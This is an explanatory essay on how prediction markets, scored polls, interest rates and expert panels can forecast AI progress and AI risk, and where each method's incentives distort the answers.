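A contract on whether something will happen before 2030 can pay YES holders as soon as it happens, but NO holders have to wait until the deadline. Suppose traders think that an OpenAI announcement, if it comes, will on average come halfway to the deadline. At 44 cents, YES is then worth buying for anyone who puts the probability above 47%, rather than the 51% needed if YES paid only at the deadline. NO is still worth buying only for those who put the probability below 35%.

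The wait now keeps out traders whose beliefs are up to nine points below the price, but only up to three points above it. This tends to make the price higher than it would be if both sides waited equally long, though the size of the effect depends on how many traders have beliefs near each edge of that range. Unequal delays also push up scored forecasts, unless the site corrects for them, as Metaculus does.

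### When winning money is worth less

A dollar may also be worth less to the winner if AI makes everybody richer. Metaculus forecasters put world economic growth five years after AGI at about 7.4% a year. Five years of growth at that rate would leave people about 23% richer than five years at 3%. For a trader whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, each dollar would be worth about 19% less than in a world without AGI.

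If v is the value of a dollar after a YES outcome relative to its value after a NO outcome, and there is no wait, the highest price this trader will pay for a small YES position is

qv / (qv + 1 − q).

If v is 0.81, a price of 44 cents corresponds to a believed probability of 49%. If AGI would make the trader twice as rich, v is 0.5 and the same price corresponds to 61%. The correction should be small for Kalshi's contracts, because an announcement by OpenAI needn't make anyone richer. It would be large for a contract on whether AI will double the size of the economy.

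People who expect AGI soon may also expect higher returns from their other investments than people who don't. Someone who thinks AI companies' shares will gain 12% a year would need to put the probability of YES above 67% before buying the 2030 contract at 44 cents, if it pays no interest. A doubter who would otherwise own a 4% bond would still buy NO if they put that probability below 35%. The most convinced believers may therefore buy stocks instead, so their optimism doesn't affect the contract's price.

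A bet on human extinction can't pay the people who predicted it. Suppose an exchange offered a ten-year contract on extinction. Nobody would buy YES to hold until the contract ended. NO would pay $1 if people survived, but a bond would also be useful only if they survived, so a saver choosing between the two can ignore the risk. If the bond yields 4% a year, NO is worth up to 67.6 cents to the saver whether she thinks the risk is 1% or 40%, so its price wouldn't indicate how likely extinction is.

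A poll with no money at stake has a similar problem. On Metaculus, 168 people have forecast whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and their combined answer is 1%. If humans do go extinct, nobody will be alive to receive a bad score, so a forecaster who wants points does best by entering the lowest number the site accepts. The 1% may be sincere, but the scoring gives forecasters no incentive to report their true estimates.

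### Disputes over what counts

Definitions cause problems even for questions about AI outcomes that people would survive. Metaculus's easier question is about an AI that can do what a typical college graduate easily can. According to The Decoder, the requirements include solving the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A single system must meet all the requirements and be able to explain itself. AI could transform most office work while the question stays open because no one has tested one system on both the game and the other tasks.

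Manifold users have bet on whether the harder Metaculus question sets too low a bar for AGI. The market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, stood at 76% in April 2026, with a tiny amount of play money at stake. When the Metaculus question resolves, the market will resolve based on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that satisfies that question AGI.

An event in June 2026 shows how much a question's wording can matter. A survey had asked forecasters when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the order didn't count because Anthropic had already released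 the models. A trader who had foreseen the government's intervention and bet on a similarly worded contract would still have been waiting for her money.

The chance of a wrong ruling pulls prices towards 50%, as the cost of waiting often does. If a trader thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening and that the judges will rule the wrong way 5% of the time, a YES share has a 14% chance of paying out.

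### Bets in which the doubter pays first

Someone who expects the world to end can still gain from a bet on it if the other side pays up front. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, only if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030.

For Caplan, the bet is a loan that earns about 5.5% a year above inflation if Yudkowsky repays it. Suppose he could earn 2% above inflation elsewhere, which would turn $100 into $129 in 13 years. The bet is better for him if the chance of collecting $200 is above 129/200, or about 65%, so the chance of doom must be below about 35%. If Yudkowsky faces the same 2% rate, the bet is good for him when he puts the chance of doom above about 35%.

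The two conditions meet at a single point, so there is no range in which neither side would trade. On an exchange, both sides give up the outside return because the platform holds their money. Here Caplan gives it up and Yudkowsky gains it, because Yudkowsky has the $100 to use in the meantime. Any two people who disagree about the risk can find terms that suit both, however long the wait.

This arrangement avoids locked collateral but adds credit risk. If Caplan thought there was a 10% chance that Yudkowsky would die, go broke or refuse to pay, he would have to put the chance of doom below 28% for the bet to be worthwhile. Yudkowsky, if he fully intended to pay, would still need to put it above 35%. That would create a no-trade range of seven points, which could be much wider for two strangers. Yudkowsky could remove the risk by depositing the $200 in advance, but he would then have to lock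 up twice as much as he received, which the arrangement was meant to avoid.

The bet also requires the believer to want money now. If Yudkowsky saved the $100, he would gain nothing if the world ended and lose about $71 if it didn't. He comes out ahead only by spending it, and a bank loan at less than 5.5% above inflation would serve him just as well. But banks don't ask borrowers how likely they think extinction is, so such loans leave no record of anyone's forecast. If many people borrowed for this reason, it would affect interest rates.

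### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish turned this idea into a test of what financial markets expect. In a 2024 working paper, they argued that transformative AI should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates whether it goes well or badly. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and people who expect AI to kill them have no reason to save. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

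In the standard model of saving,

real interest rate = impatience + θ × growth in spending + yearly risk of extinction,

where θ measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. It is 1 for someone who values money by its logarithm. With impatience of 1% a year, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would raise it to 8%, and growth of 7.4% would raise it to 8.4%.

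Chow and his colleagues also found that long-term real rates tend to be higher where forecasters expect faster growth, as the model predicts. They concluded from low real rates that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) used the same kind of evidence. In May 2023, the real rate was 1.2% for one year and 1.6% for 30 years, and the paper called the one-year rate "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years. But a one-year loan ends long before 2043, so its interest rate is weak evidence about events in the 2030s, and the 30-year rate is better evidence.

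Even so, a long-term rate can hide a substantial chance of AGI. Suppose growth stays at 2% for 15 years and may then rise to 7.4% for the next 15. With θ at 1, the 30-year rate depends on the probability of the jump as follows.

| Chance that growth jumps after 15 years | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 5.7% |

A 20% chance adds only 0.4 percentage points to the rate, and government borrowing or a change in saving habits could easily add as much. The model also predicts a rate of 3% without any AI, nearly twice the rate in May 2023, so it is a poor guide to the normal level. Thirty-year inflation-protected US bonds paid about 2.5% for much of 2025. The rise since 2023 is in the direction the argument predicts, but that doesn't show what caused it.

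One reply to Chow and his colleagues is that expecting AI could make people save more. Workers who think they will lose their jobs to machines may put money aside while they still have wages, which would push rates down. The gains might also go to a small group, leaving most savers no richer. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) instead models people competing for wealth because those who own more when AI arrives will control more of the automated labour. This competition raises one-year interest rates in the model to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. If that model is right, low rates are even stronger evidence that investors don't expect such AI soon.

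Another reply is that investors may be wrong, and those who know better can't correct the interest rate. The bond market is enormous, so a few people with modest savings can't move it. They could bet against long-term bonds and profit as soon as other investors came to agree with them. But if nobody agreed until the AI arrived, they would have to finance the bet for years, and if the AI killed everyone they would never collect. The long wait, small bankrolls and worthless payoff that limit bets on AI contracts also limit this trade.

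The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the bond market's reactions more directly in 2025. They found that long-term US yields typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or saw less chance of an extreme outcome. Yields would have risen in that model if each release had made investors expect transformative AI sooner. But there were few releases, and other news also moves bonds.

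Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* notes that AGI could make one company rich and destroy another, and that a government might take the profits. A high price for AI shares may mean that investors expect good profits from ordinary software, without AGI.

### How recent AI forecasts fared

Like investors, many forecasters may have expected too little progress from AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table shows some of the comparisons, including Todd's own forecasts, which were more bullish than most.

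| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
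| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that a panel of experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd's own forecast was 7% by December 2027. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

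Superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament made the same kind of error. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts assigned 24.6%.

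None of these people had money locked up in their forecasts, so the cost of waiting can't have caused their errors. It couldn't have caused errors of this size in a market either. A hypothetical contract, opened in August 2025, pays one cent for each point AI scores on FrontierMath at the end of 2026. If every trader expects 32 points and could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the price could be anywhere from 30 to 36 cents. The wait would explain an error of at most four points, but the forecast was too low by more than 60.

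For the Olympiad, waiting would even have made the market's forecast look better. Suppose traders in the summer of 2022 had all believed the superforecasters' 2.3%. With three years to wait and 4% annual interest available elsewhere, nobody would have paid more than 87 cents for NO, so the price of YES could have been as high as 13 cents. That is closer to what happened than 2.3%, but only because of the interest traders would have lost by holding NO, which would have raised the price of YES just as much if the event had never happened.

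Todd attributes the misses to AI progress speeding up after 2024, when forecasters didn't know whether the faster trend would last. His own early forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. The misses therefore aren't independent. One wrong assumption could have produced most of them, so a long list of misses is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it looks.

Some forecasts were about right or expected change too soon. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now. Todd expected AI companies to reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, which is probably too high. The Decoder reported that Metaculus users once expected weakly general AI in January 2026 but later moved their forecast to September 2027. Adjusting every AI forecast toward faster progress would have made these forecasts less accurate.

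### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects monthly AI forecasts from experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Panellists don't have to stake money on their forecasts, so no capital is locked up, but the institute still has to decide how to resolve questions such as "Does AGI exist?"

The Forecasting Research Institute lets its panel decide whether AGI exists. In the eighth survey, from April and May 2026, panellists gave the probability that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that it does. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median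 probability of 80% among experts. If the panel does agree, the median expert expects this to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave a median of 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Multiplying the two expert medians gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039. In the month the survey opened, Kalshi's traders priced an OpenAI announcement of AGI before 2030 at 44 cents. Locked-up capital can't explain the gap, since even the lower edge of the no-trade range was 35% without interest, for a deadline ten years earlier. The likelier reason is that the forecasts cover different events, since OpenAI can announce AGI long before a majority of experts agree that AI beats professionals at nearly everything.

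Asking people to predict a panel's verdict can also confuse readers. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its first report because of a question that asked what share of panellists would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress. A forecaster who is sure that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid progress" and the rest will choose something slower may think rapid progress has almost no chance of being the majority view, but readers could mistake her answer for a 25% chance of rapid progress. A comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks it for revising both the report and the post.

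The panel's short-range forecasts show how quickly such numbers can go out of date. Panellists predicted the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research group METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

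Panellists have raised their longer-range expectations too. They rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both the first and eighth surveys, nine months apart, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The survey let them act on new evidence by changing a number, without the expense of a ten-year bet.

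The ninth survey, from May and June 2026, asked about disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. The experts' answers about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity depended on how fast AI develops.

| AI causes a catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
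|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A market would have trouble estimating any of the numbers in this table. At an interest rate of 4% a year, a contract that closes in 2050 could trade at 5 cents or 50 cents even if its traders believed the risk was 1%. The survey can at least record the difference between 1% and 5%, but nobody will know for decades whether the respondents were well calibrated.

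### Which method suits which AI question

How long a market can usefully run depends on how precise an answer people need. If the no-trade range should be at most five percentage points wide and traders can earn 4% elsewhere, a contract that pays no interest can run for about 15 months. One that pays 3.5% can run for almost eight years. These figures account only for the cost of waiting, so traders with better bets to make will still stay away.

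| Time to resolution | Clear outcome | Disputed outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 months | Real-money market | Market with a named judge, or a poll |
| 15 months to 8 years | Market that pays interest, plus a scored poll | Poll on measurable parts of the question |
| Over 8 years | Scored poll, plus markets on early signs | Two panels that predict each other's forecasts |

A company's valuation when it goes public belongs in the top left, as does a benchmark score next summer if the organisers publish it on a fixed date. If few people want to trade on these questions, a sponsor can pay for an automated market maker, which will help much more here than on a question about 2040.

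A poll suits the question of whether AGI will arrive within five years better than a market does, because people disagree about what AGI means and a market's price can't show how much. Organisers can split the question into parts that have clear answers, such as the length of task AI can complete, its share of paid work and the revenue it earns. Markets can forecast the parts that settle within a year or two. Those parts may not cover what people mean by AGI, but forecasters will find out soon if they are wrong about them.

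Reciprocal scoring is most useful for questions that will not resolve in time to score the forecasters, such as the catastrophe forecasts for 2100. Superforecasters and experts both greatly underestimated AI progress in mathematics, so two panels could easily share an error about AI. Organisers should therefore also score the panellists on AI questions that settle soon. People can bet on extinction by having the person who doubts it pay first, which gives both sides a stake, but this works only between people who trust each other, and the sums are likely to be small.

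AI forecasters now offer another way to get answers without tying up capital. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on its own benchmark. In the contest Wilson (2026) describes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily have been chance.

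An AI forecaster can answer thousands of questions about 2040 at little cost, including ones too obscure for any market. But if it trades with real money, its owner gives up what that money could have earned elsewhere, just as any other trader does. Alexander thinks the open problem is how well its skill carries over to unusual questions, such as what would happen to the stock market if a particular party won an election. Its skill on distant questions is even harder to check, because these systems haven't existed long enough for any of their ten-year forecasts to be resolved.
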